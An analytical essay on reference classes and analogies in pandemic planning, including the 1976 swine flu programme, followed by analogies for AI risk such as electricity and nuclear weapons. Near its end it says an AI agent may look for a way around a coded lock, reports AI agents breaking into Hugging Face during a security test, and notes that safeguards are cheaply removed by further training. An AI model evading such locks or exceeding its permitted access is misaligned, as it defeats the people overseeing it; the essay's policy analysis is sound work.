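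The measure is rough. Testing changed between the two periods, and a country could score well because very many people there caught the milder Omicron variant in 2022. The point about R is also only partly right. Nothing special happens at exactly 1, as Streicher and Broadbent argue, but a country where R stays well below 1 for months ends up with far fewer new cases than one where it stays well above 1. For example, if a country starts with 1,000 new cases per round of infection and few people are immune, then after 30 rounds of five days each, or about five months, an R of 1.01 gives about 1,350 cases per round and an R of 0.99 about 740, while an R of 1.1 gives about 17,000 and an R of 0.9 about 40.

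Streicher and Broadbent also criticise governments that aimed for suppression for having no Plan B in case they missed it. Many assumed that they should continue or try harder. South Africa and Melbourne both had lockdowns during which R stayed above 1 for an extended period. Closing schools might be worthwhile if it brings about elimination, but it may do more harm than good if it only reduces cases slightly. A government that has clearly missed elimination might therefore be right to reopen schools even while cases are rising. Streicher and Broadbent infer the fixation on suppression largely from the lack of published guidance on what to do next, and they do not show how ministers reasoned. However, New Zealand's inquiries did find such a gap in planning in 2021.

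Advocates of elimination agree that it is a real threshold, and they disagree mainly about how many countries could reach it. Boyd and his colleagues argue that the purpose of a lockdown under elimination is to stop transmission within a few weeks so that people can return to normal life, whereas mitigation requires restrictions on and off for much longer. The Public Health Communication Centre adds that New Zealand had lighter restrictions on average than most countries that chose suppression or mitigation, though it concedes that Auckland's long lockdown was a serious drawback. Mongolia, which is not an island, also had fewer deaths than expected. This is a good case for trying elimination early where the borders allow it, but it does not answer the complaint about Plan B, because a country that tries and fails still needs one.

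### How much the template can explain

The excess death figures allow a rough upper estimate of the template's effect. The United States had about 93 more excess deaths per 100,000 than the average of the five places that pursued elimination, and Western Europe had about 30 more. Western Europe had also prepared mainly for influenza, so something else must explain the other 63 or so American deaths per 100,000. The shared template might account for at most about a third of the American gap, and geography, the date of arrival and trust also explain part of that third. The estimate may be too low, because a poor template could do more harm in a badly run response.

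New Zealand's experience also suggests that the choice of template had a modest effect, since the government was able to drop its influenza plan within weeks. The template did the most harm where officials had relied on it for years beforehand, as in the UK, because setting up laboratories and training contact tracers takes longer than changing strategy. The best evidence against the influenza template is the inquiries' record of what officials had failed to build, and comparisons of national death tolls add little to it.

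## Research on choosing reference classes and analogies

UK officials expected influenza partly because they had counted four influenza pandemics in a hundred years. A count of the new respiratory viruses of the previous two decades would also have been accurate, and most of those were coronaviruses. Forecasters call the set of cases behind such a count a reference class. The reference class problem is that any event belongs to many classes, often with different frequencies, and the data don't show which class to use.

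### One event in many classes

The logician John Venn described the reference class problem in the nineteenth century. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) explains it with an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. William Smith, a 40-year-old American who smokes heavily, wants to know whether he will be alive in 15 years. His estimate will depend on whether he uses statistics on 40-year-old American men or on heavy smokers.

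The choice of reference class can affect a prison sentence. In December 1991 Charles Shonubi arrived at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport with 427.7 grams of heroin, and evidence at his trial showed that he had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total for all eight. The court first multiplied the last load by eight, which gives about 3.4 kilograms, but an appeal court wanted more specific evidence. Analysts then estimated the earlier loads from 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between his first and last trips. Scholars have since asked why the analysts did not use all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at every airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on a New York bridge, and using toll collectors as the reference class would have produced a very different estimate.

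In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. These requirements conflict because each added feature makes the class more like the case at hand but leaves fewer cases in it. In the extreme, the class contains only the case itself, which is how the first court arrived at its figure for Shonubi. Salmon added a test for which features to include. If A is the starting class, B the outcome and C a further feature, C should help define the class only if knowing it changes the probability of the outcome, so that P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | A). Smoking passes this test for Smith's survival, and hair colour presumably does not.

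Planners can hardly apply the test to pandemics, because there have been too few to estimate either probability. Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes avoid the trade-off between narrow and reliable reference classes, because they can use very many features and still predict new cases accurately. But they need a large dataset to do this, and Hallett's table of major epidemics and pandemics since 1889 has only 11 rows.

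### Influenza or a coronavirus

The rule of succession, a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, shows how much the choice of class matters even with so few cases. If s of n past cases had some feature, the probability that the next case will have it is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula assumes that each case independently has the same unknown probability p of having the feature, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely before any cases are known. It gives the average value of p given the known cases. In effect, it adds one imaginary case with the feature and one without, which stops a forecaster from calling something impossible because it is missing from a handful of cases.

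One possible class is the respiratory pandemics from 1918 to 2009. If there were four, all caused by influenza, the probability that the next is influenza is (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 5/6, or 83%. Another class is the new respiratory viruses that spread between people internationally from 2000 until Covid-19 appeared: SARS, the 2009 swine flu virus and MERS. Two of the three were coronaviruses, so the probability that the next is a coronavirus is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 3/5, or 60%.

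The first count is open to dispute. Hallett's table contains five influenza outbreaks in that period because it includes the "Russian flu" of 1977. Someone interested in viruses that jump from animals could leave that outbreak out, since the table lists it as not having come from animals. But it killed an estimated 700,000 people worldwide, more than the 284,000 who died in the 2009 pandemic. The cause of the 1889 pandemic is also uncertain. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Reference Table of Previous Pandemics and Major Epidemics* (2023) suggests a human coronavirus called OC43 "or possibly influenza". The probabilities below are illustrative and were not calculated by Hallett or the Inquiry's experts.

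| Reference class before Covid-19 | Cases | Coronaviruses | Probability that the next is a coronavirus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory pandemics 1918–2009, without 1977 | 4 | 0 | 1/6 (17%) |
| Respiratory pandemics 1918–2009, with 1977 | 5 | 0 | 1/7 (14%) |
| Respiratory pandemics 1889–2009, if a coronavirus caused the first | 6 | 1 | 2/8 (25%) |
| New respiratory viruses spreading internationally since 2000 | 3 | 2 | 3/5 (60%) |
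| Large outbreaks since 2000 that stopped short of a pandemic | 4 | 3 | 4/6 (67%) |

The last class comes from Hallett, who counts SARS, Ebola and two MERS outbreaks. Counting MERS once would bring the probability back to 60%.

These estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The first three classes contain only viruses that caused pandemics, while the other two include viruses that health authorities contained. To predict the cause of the next pandemic, a planner needs to know how often each kind of virus appears and how often it then causes a pandemic. The planner can make a rough estimate from the three viruses since 2000 by assuming that the next new virus will be either influenza or a coronavirus. The formula then gives a 2/5 chance of influenza and a 3/5 chance of a coronavirus. The one influenza virus caused a pandemic, so the formula gives the next one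 a 2/3 chance of doing so. Neither coronavirus did, so the next one has a 1/4 chance. The next new virus therefore has about a 27% chance (2/5 × 2/3) of causing an influenza pandemic and a 15% chance (3/5 × 1/4) of causing a coronavirus pandemic. If it does cause a pandemic, the probability that it is a coronavirus is about 36%.

This figure is more relevant than 14% or 67%, but it still comes from three cases. Even the simpler estimate of 60% is very uncertain. Under the formula's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the true value is between about 25% and 90%.

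Planners could have made a better decision without settling on one class. The first four rows and the combined estimate all concern respiratory viruses, and in most of them influenza is the more likely cause of a pandemic, so UK officials had good reason to plan for it first. But even the lowest estimate in the table puts the chance of a coronavirus at one in seven, which is far too high for a country to have no plan for a coronavirus pandemic.

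### The outside view

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They take an inside view, basing their forecasts on their own plans and scenarios, and become too optimistic. Someone who takes the outside view sets most of those details aside and asks how a reference class of similar cases turned out.

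Daniel Kahneman traced the idea to a school textbook that he was writing with colleagues in Jerusalem in the 1970s. He asked each of them to write down how long they would need to finish, and every answer was between a year and a half and two and a half years. He then asked one colleague, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken roughly seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had still given an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's.

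Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested the idea in two studies. The first was about private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies and try to sell them at a profit. An outside view based on a whole class of comparable investments worked better than a few analogies the investor happened to know. McKinsey Quarterly describes an exercise of this kind in which investors made a detailed forecast for one deal and then compared it with similar investments. Their median expected return before the comparison was about 50%. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* uses the 50% figure differently, reporting that investors' forecasts were 50% higher for their own deals than for similar outside deals. The investors lowered their forecasts once they learned of the gap. This correction is sensible if the deal is about average,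 but a lower forecast is not always more accurate.

The second study compared ways of forecasting film revenue. The researchers proposed similarity-based forecasting, which gives more weight to the past films that most resemble the new one. In its simplest form, the forecast is a weighted average. If three earlier films earned $20 million, $40 million and $100 million, and a forecaster gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the forecast is $34 million, compared with about $53 million for a plain average. The method produced better forecasts than regression models, which estimate how much features such as budget or genre usually add to revenue. McKinsey's *How cognitive biases can torpedo your decisions* notes that film executives overestimate revenue most of the time, and reports that choosing the right reference projects reduces error by 70%.

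Some governments have adopted the outside view for construction. According to strategy+business' *Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management*, the UK Treasury and transport department require forecasters to estimate infrastructure costs using data from similar past projects, and Denmark and Switzerland have similar rules.

These findings are harder to apply to emergency plans, because film forecasters have many releases to study each year and soon learn what each one earned. The research also mostly concerns optimism about one's own project. Officials who planned for a scenario with 820,000 deaths were not optimistic about the threat, so the closest parallel is their confidence in the response. Lovallo estimates that about 90% of companies planning to enter a new market make no plan for how their competitors will react. The UK's economic planners likewise left out the cost of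 the government's own response.

### Which analogies come to mind

Planners without a large class of cases usually reason from one or two that they remember. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) divides this process into three steps. People retrieve possible source cases from memory, map each one onto the problem, and choose the best match. Two cases may resemble each other on the surface, because they involve similar things, or in structure, because similar causes lead to similar effects.

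Their example is a drone manufacturer that wants to charge customers by the flight hour instead of selling them drones. A close match is Rolls-Royce, which kept ownership of its jet engines and charged customers for their use. The more familiar comparison, with companies that sell razors and profit from the blades, fits less well because the drone maker would have to pay for maintenance and spare parts. That comparison relies on a surface similarity, as does grouping viruses by family for contact tracing, when the tracer needs to know when infected people become infectious.

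In the early 1980s the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied how well people use an analogy they have just read. They told participants about a general who captures a fortress by dividing his army and sending small groups along several roads. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would damage healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one of their 1983 experiments, 8 of 28 people (29%) solved the problem without a hint. When the experimenters hinted that a story might help, 14 of 28 (50%) did. With groups this small, chance could explain the difference, although Sen and colleagues also found that hints helped.

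Gick and Holyoak gave participants only one relevant story, so they did not have to choose between analogies. Sen and colleagues gave 199 business school students in France both the story of the doctor's rays and a story about dolphins that illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. Each student then had six minutes to work on one of two business problems. The problem about supplying a factory had the same structure as the rays story, and the problem about staff training had the same structure as the dolphin story.

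Most students failed to solve the problems, even with a hint. Without one, 6.3% solved the factory problem and 20.3% solved the training problem, compared with 8.7% and 37% with a hint. Each of the 107 students in the groups without a hint had one relevant story, but when asked which story they had used, only 16 named it and 91 did not. Students named a wrong story 4 times, so they failed to use the right analogy far more often than they chose a wrong one.

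The researchers gave the same tasks to eight large language models in 512 trials. Once the models had a hint, they found the relevant story almost every time, but they often reported using the irrelevant one as well. Some of these wrong matches were quite persuasive, such as the argument that a company should give each department its own training because the doctor splits one strong ray into several weak ones. The advice is coherent but has nothing to do with survivorship bias. Sen and colleagues suggest using models to collect possible analogies and people to choose among them. That suggestion may already be out of date, because the models date from 2023 to 2025 and the ones designed for step-by-step reasoning came close to the students' accuracy in choosing. The measure is also imperfect, since people and models cannot always tell which story influenced them.

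The stories in these experiments were unfamiliar, but officials often have a famous event in mind before they start. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, tested whether irrelevant reminders of familiar cases affect people's judgments. In two of the studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. In the third, 42 political science students recommended a response to an invented international crisis, and irrelevant similarities to past conflicts influenced their recommendations.

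Later experiments suggest the effect is usually small. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) had participants read one of two explanations for the Second World War. One blamed the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919, and the other the concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938. Participants then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in nuclear negotiations with Iran, and estimated what Iran would do over the next five years. If they were reasoning by analogy, they should have been more pessimistic when the American approach matched the mistake they had just read about.

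In the first study, with 132 participants, those in the matching conditions were on average about 12 points more pessimistic on a 200-point scale. In the second, with 392, the averages were almost the same. Across all four of the researchers' studies, the effect was only 0.08 standard deviations, but it was 0.24 among people who knew less than average about the current situation. That is still modest, but it suggests that historical lessons influence people most when they know least about the new case, as officials do at the start of an epidemic.

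### The 1976 swine flu programme

A real case of this kind occurred in the United States in 1976, when health officials tried to vaccinate the whole population against an influenza pandemic that never came. Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reconstructed the decision from documents and interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which they wrote at the request of the next health secretary, Joseph Califano.

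In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, developed respiratory illnesses. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The CDC found swine influenza in the dead man and three others. Investigators eventually identified 13 men who had fallen ill with it and estimated that up to 500 had been infected. They found no person-to-person spread outside the camp, where another influenza strain was already dominant.

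Experts believed the virus was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and some also thought a pandemic was due. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher, had just written in the *New York Times* that pandemics came exactly 11 years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. He admitted that this reading of the past was "perhaps simplistic", but it persuaded him that another was coming soon. The pattern consists of two intervals and depends on which outbreaks count. Hallett's table omits 1946, and its influenza outbreaks are 39, 11, 9 and 32 years apart.

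At a meeting of a committee of outside experts at the CDC on 10 March, Reuel Stallones, a dean of public health, argued that a pandemic had followed whenever scientists had found a new strain before, most recently in 1957 and 1968. Under the rule of succession, two pandemics from two new strains would make the probability of another 3/4. But scientists had noticed those strains because they spread widely. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that similar clusters of swine influenza might have gone unreported, and nobody knew how many. If 20 such clusters had died out, the estimate would be 3/24, or about 13%. Stallones's count suffered from survivorship bias, the flaw that Sen and colleagues later asked students to detect.

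Most committee members told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number at the meeting. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what developments would lead the group to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, but he did not get an answer.

David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum that described the choice as "go or no go". The facts he listed included the connection with the 1918 pandemic and the 450,000 Americans who died in it. He recommended that the government spend $134 million and aim to immunise 213 million people in three months. When David Mathews, the health secretary, asked how likely a pandemic was, an official told him the probability was unknown. President Gerald Ford announced the programme that month.

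Vaccination began on 1 October. On 16 December the government suspended it to investigate cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a side effect that often causes paralysis and can be fatal. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine.

Officials may have been right to act even though no pandemic came. Even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2% and it would have killed a tenth as many Americans as in 1918, the expected toll was 900 lives. That could justify manufacturing a vaccine. Injecting healthy people was a separate decision with its own risks, and officials could have postponed it. Sencer's staff argued against waiting because a vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus faster than that. Alexander thought good surveillance would give people in Seattle enough warning to get vaccinated after an outbreak in Denver. The committee never properly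 discussed this disagreement.

### Listing likenesses and differences

Neustadt later worked with the historian Ernest May on ways for officials to avoid such mistakes. In their method, described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, officials first list what is known, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody proposes an analogy, they also list how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs. This helps because, according to the encyclopedia article *The Role of Analogies in Crisis Decision Making*, people who draw an analogy often underestimate the differences.

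The committee of March 1976 could have made these lists from information it already had. Its members knew that the virus had spread between recruits and that most people under 50 had no antibodies against it. It was unclear how dangerous the virus was and whether it was still spreading. Many experts presumed that a pandemic follows whenever influenza's surface proteins change this much.

The similarities to 1918 included a related virus, spread between people and the vulnerability of young adults. But doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many patients in 1918. Related viruses had caused only mild illness in the 1920s, and weeks of searching had found no spread beyond one camp. The similarities mainly concerned who could catch the virus, while the differences concerned how far it would spread and how many people it would kill. Sencer's memorandum gave the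 1918 death toll without making this distinction.

Neustadt and May also wanted experts to state their odds. If an expert is reluctant, an official can propose a number to give the press and ask whether the expert would stand by it. When two experts give different numbers, others can ask why. Asking for odds in 1976 would have shown that most of the committee thought a pandemic unlikely, although Kilbourne thought it very likely.

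They recommended Alexander's question for the same purpose. An expert who has to say what evidence would change the plan must explain which features of the past case matter.

Neustadt and May drew these lessons largely from decisions that had gone badly, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Vietnam War. Leaders may have skipped the same steps in many decisions that turned out well, so it is unclear from these cases how much the method helps. Officials can complete the lists in an afternoon, but to judge which differences are important, they also need some understanding of what caused the earlier outcome.

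### When there are few precedents or none

Most emergencies that worry planners are too rare for good statistics. To estimate a frequency of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a forecaster needs about 96 cases (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1²). At five pandemics a century, collecting them would take more than 1,900 years, and the early ones would predate aircraft and antibiotics. With no cases, the rule of succession gives any event a probability of (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or one half. If the forecaster distinguishes three possible outcomes instead of two, the corresponding rule gives one third, so the estimate depends only on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities.

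One supporter of the outside view, quoted in strategy+business, concedes that precedents are hard to find for new technologies, but argues that most large projects use technology that others have already tried.

When there are few cases, people who disagree can also choose the reference classes that suit them. David Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, asks how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, then about 37, might live. A forecaster could start from North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, or from Kim's family, where his brother died at 46 and his grandfather at 82. The most relevant class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme, but Kim is its only member. In debates about AI, Manheim expects one side to cite earlier technologies that people thought would change everything and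 the other to cite the evolution of intelligence.

Manheim, known as a superforecaster for his results in forecasting tournaments, argues that every reference class depends on a model of how the world works. He advises forecasters to consult several classes and does not claim to have a rule for picking the right one. One dissatisfied reader offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem by the end of the following year. When others asked how to weight the classes, Manheim replied that a causal model is more useful than a set of weights because it shows which statistics matter.

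Causal models can also make forecasters overconfident. Manheim describes people who forecast Covid-19 deaths by running an epidemic model 100 times with different values of R. The results fell within a narrow range, so the forecasters felt sure of them. But the model's assumptions no longer held once schools reopened or people became more careful as cases rose.

Calling a weak comparison an "outside view" can give it more authority than it deserves. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complains that people now use the term for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The studies of investors and films tested reference classes, so they do not support these other methods. Kokotajlo treats an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since it can rest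 on fewer cases and looser similarities. He recommends that people stop using the term "outside view" and name the specific method instead.

Some readers disagreed with Kokotajlo. One still found the distinction helpful and thought it was enough to ask people what they meant. Another used "outside" for arguments from patterns and "inside" for arguments from mechanisms. That distinction is useful, but Kokotajlo's advice is safer for a written plan, because readers can see how weak the evidence is when a planner writes "we are relying on one outbreak, in South Korea" instead of "on the outside view."

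Even a short list of cases can help if planners ask about the feature their plan depends on. Contact tracers care less about whether the next virus is influenza than about whether it infects many people without causing symptoms. According to Hallett's table, which uses estimates from research available before 2020, such infections were widespread in all five respiratory pandemics between 1918 and 2009. The rule of succession therefore gives a probability of 6/7, or 86%, that they will be widespread in the next one. All five pandemics were influenza, which weakens the inference, but there is also a causal reason to expect this pattern. A disease that makes nearly everyone it infects visibly ill, like SARS, is easier to contain. Someone who reasoned this way in 2019 would have expected a pandemic coronavirus, unlike SARS, to infect many people without causing symptoms.

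Even when a threat is new, parts of the response to it often have precedents. In January 2020 there were no statistics on earlier Covid-19 pandemics, but South Korean officials knew how long it had taken them to get Zika tests into use, and American officials knew how many respirators their stockpile had lost in 2009. Planners can use records like these to estimate how long a response will take and what will run out, even if they cannot quantify the threat itself.

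## Comparisons used in AI risk planning, and the nuclear one in detail

Pandemic planners had about five cases a century to learn from, but people who plan for an AI catastrophe have none, so they draw on other fields. *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 things that people have compared AI to, including a brain, an animal, a judge, a weapon and electricity. Researchers who study safety regulation also often use aviation, which is not on the list.

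Planners who take one of these comparisons as their template will prepare for different failures, and they will take different things for granted.

| Comparison | Main worry | Likely plan | What the plan takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | Defects that injure users | Safety standards and tests before sale | Harm begins after the sale |
| Aviation | Crashes and near misses | Incident reports and accident investigations | People can learn from one accident in time to prevent a worse one |
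| Electricity | Slow or unequal adoption | Training and gradual changes in the law | There is time to adapt |
| Nuclear weapons | Races between states and spread to new owners | Treaties, inspections and export controls | Governments can find and control what matters |
| Animal | A creature that injures somebody | Liability rules for owners | The owner could have restrained it |

Maas points out, for example, that product safety rules may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system.

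It is less clear how much such comparisons influence people. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The first group favoured law enforcement, as did most of the second, but the second put more emphasis on measures like those in public health. A comparison probably has a more lasting effect once officials write it into a law or an agency's remit, because later officials inherit it.

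### Electricity and gradual change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for gradual adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They distinguish three stages, in which AI methods are invented, useful products are developed, and people and organisations adopt those products. Even if invention speeds up, they argue, the other two stages will limit how fast AI changes the world.

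Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their factories around production lines, and they then had to hire and train workers differently. Safety concerns also slow adoption. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

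If change is slow, governments have time to notice harm and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, meaning steps that limit the damage from failures nobody can predict in detail. These include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events and stronger defences for computer networks. They oppose non-proliferation, the policy of limiting how many people or countries have powerful AI, because it would leave many users dependent on a few models, and one flaw or leak could then affect them all.

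They prefer to compare AI accidents with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not reactors, because a country that ran an unsafe reactor suffered the consequences itself. Reactor accidents can also harm other countries, as fallout from Chernobyl did in 1986. The reasoning works less well for AI, because people in many countries can use the same faulty model on the same day.

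Narayanan and Kapoor also say there is no useful reference class for AI risk, so estimates of its probability have little basis. Yet they use a reference class, mainly electricity, computers and the internet, to predict that AI adoption will be slow. Three cases are too few for a reliable frequency, but their forecast is better than a count of cases because they explain why adoption took so long, and that explanation could also apply to AI.

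The AI Futures Project disputes that explanation in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group makes forecasts, and its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, the critic of the term "outside view". It argues that the most eager users, rather than cautious hospitals, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions' approval.

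Their main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. The AI Futures Project expected this to begin within two to ten years. AI companies could use AI in their own research without having to rebuild factories or persuade cautious customers. Generators never designed better generators, so if the group is right, the history of electricity is a poor guide.

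The AI Futures Project also compares Narayanan and Kapoor with some commentators on Covid-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a debate between "growthers", who extrapolated the rise in cases, and "base-raters", who thought the world seldom changes so quickly and turned out to be wrong. But the group chose this example after everyone knew the outcome, and it concedes that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. Its better argument, which doesn't depend on Covid-19, is that people who are very uncertain about a danger have no reason to act as if they were certain of being safe.

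Both sides have since described what would settle the matter. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they agreed that the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful if, within a decade, developers built and deployed AI that could do virtually everything people do, at least as well as the best of them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan again defended the view as one that holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He added that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research.

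Planners who rely on the electricity template therefore know in advance when to drop it, unlike the advisers who recommended that New Zealand keep its elimination strategy in 2021. But they may struggle to learn in time that self-improvement has begun, because it would start inside private companies. Both camps warn that a secret acceleration would be dangerous, and both want companies to report on their systems' abilities, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers.

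### Comparisons chosen to persuade

Barnett (2024) argues in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* that people often choose comparisons to support a conclusion. He quotes ten examples from writers and researchers, who liken AI to things such as an alien species, an engineered virus and a sorcerer's apprentice. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, had compared training an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may seem charming but could attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. Either comparison can illustrate a possibility, but it gives no evidence of how likely an AI system is to turn on people.

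Barnett accepts analogies that explain an idea. He also accepts analogies as examples from a reference class if the person making the argument has looked for all the relevant cases, including those that count against it. Even a complete count of tame and dangerous animals would help little in assessing AI risk unless there were some reason to think that training software resembles raising animals.

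Readers raised two good objections. David Manheim, the forecaster who advises consulting several reference classes, noted that Barnett's own forecast was a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, which Manheim considered reasoning by an unstated analogy. Chris Leong thought most people need something concrete to hold on to, and suggested pairing each analogy with a rival and explaining where AI falls between the two. Leong also pointed out that Cotra's interviewer had raised a comparison with Google Maps. Barnett replied that few serious optimists think of AI that way. Barnett's ten quotations show that selective comparisons occur, but they cannot show how common they are.

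Politicians also compare AI development to a race. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects that such language distorts people's understanding of AI and misdirects their concern. If officials use a race as their template, they will plan to go faster and see safety work as a delay.

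### Forty-three works on the nuclear comparison

Politicians often compare AI to nuclear weapons, as in AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026), and researchers have studied the comparison in detail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and groups them into four problem areas.

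Some researchers study the early years of a dangerous technology. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret, with limited success, and Soviet spies later got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Toby Ord concludes that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to give them a long lead for safety work.

A second area is strategy between rival states. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. In their version, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states hold back from seeking dominance through AI because rivals could sabotage their data centres. Other researchers have modelled the AI race and found that investment in safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

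The remaining areas are international institutions, including treaties, and domestic safety rules. Researchers working on domestic rules mostly study nuclear power. One proposal would require AI developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit before they proceed, as nuclear plant operators must. Another would adapt nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps the damages and requires insurance.

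Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful despite the differences between the technologies, but the selection of works favours this conclusion. Hatz included only works that used a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so researchers who looked at the nuclear record and found nothing to apply to AI were less likely to be included.

### Six features that nuclear controls rely on

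Whether a nuclear measure would work for AI depends on whether AI shares the feature that makes the measure work for nuclear technology. Export controls and limits on nuclear material rely on scarce physical inputs. Nobody can build a bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and few states can produce either on an industrial scale. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reported that the United States and China controlled more than two thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI. This dependence on scarce physical inputs is the best match between the two technologies, and several proposals for controlling AI start from it.

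But the amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics, while developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 300 in five years (10,000 / 2⁵). Maas describes a similar problem in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" but set the thresholds as if the technology would change far more slowly than it did. In 2026, chip controls can still slow a state or company that wants to train the most capable models. They do much less to prevent others from reproducing older abilities, which gets cheaper each year.

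Nuclear inspections rely on reactors, centrifuges and fuel shipments being fairly easy to notice. Chips give off no radiation, and an inspector who finds a hall full of them cannot tell by looking whether they are being used to forecast the weather or train a dangerous model. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, argues that inspectors could reduce this problem to a level that nuclear inspectors have coped with, if they concentrate on chips and somebody develops the methods beforehand. At present, an inspector could probably find a large data centre but would need its owner's help to learn what was running inside.

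Ownership matters because arms control treaties are agreements between governments, which own the weapons. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Companies are still in the lead. In September 2026, Trump had several top executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). An AI treaty would therefore work only if governments also passed laws binding their companies. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space.

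Warheads and AI models differ even more in how easily they can be copied. Arms control treaties can limit the number of warheads because each one takes material and labour to build. A trained AI model is a file, and sending a one-terabyte file at one gigabit a second takes a little over two hours. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall it, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little further training. In 2024 many models one generation behind the best were free to download, and in late 2026 the best free ones were still only some months behind. No nuclear measure deals with this kind of spread, because nobody can copy a warhead like a file.

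Nuclear technology also has civilian value, which governments have used to strike a bargain. The United States has nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. They can give up enrichment and still have electricity. Governments could also offer AI's benefits in return for restraint, as Cullen O'Keefe proposes in "Chips for Peace". But they could not make AI safe to share by leaving out one step, as they do with enrichment, because the same system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

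Finally, an AI agent can pursue goals, unlike a warhead. The United States developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, and shared the idea with the Soviet Union. Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, has called for an equivalent for AI. Such a lock would help against thieves, but an AI agent may look for a way around it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Sinha names that incident as one trigger of the public alarm in September.

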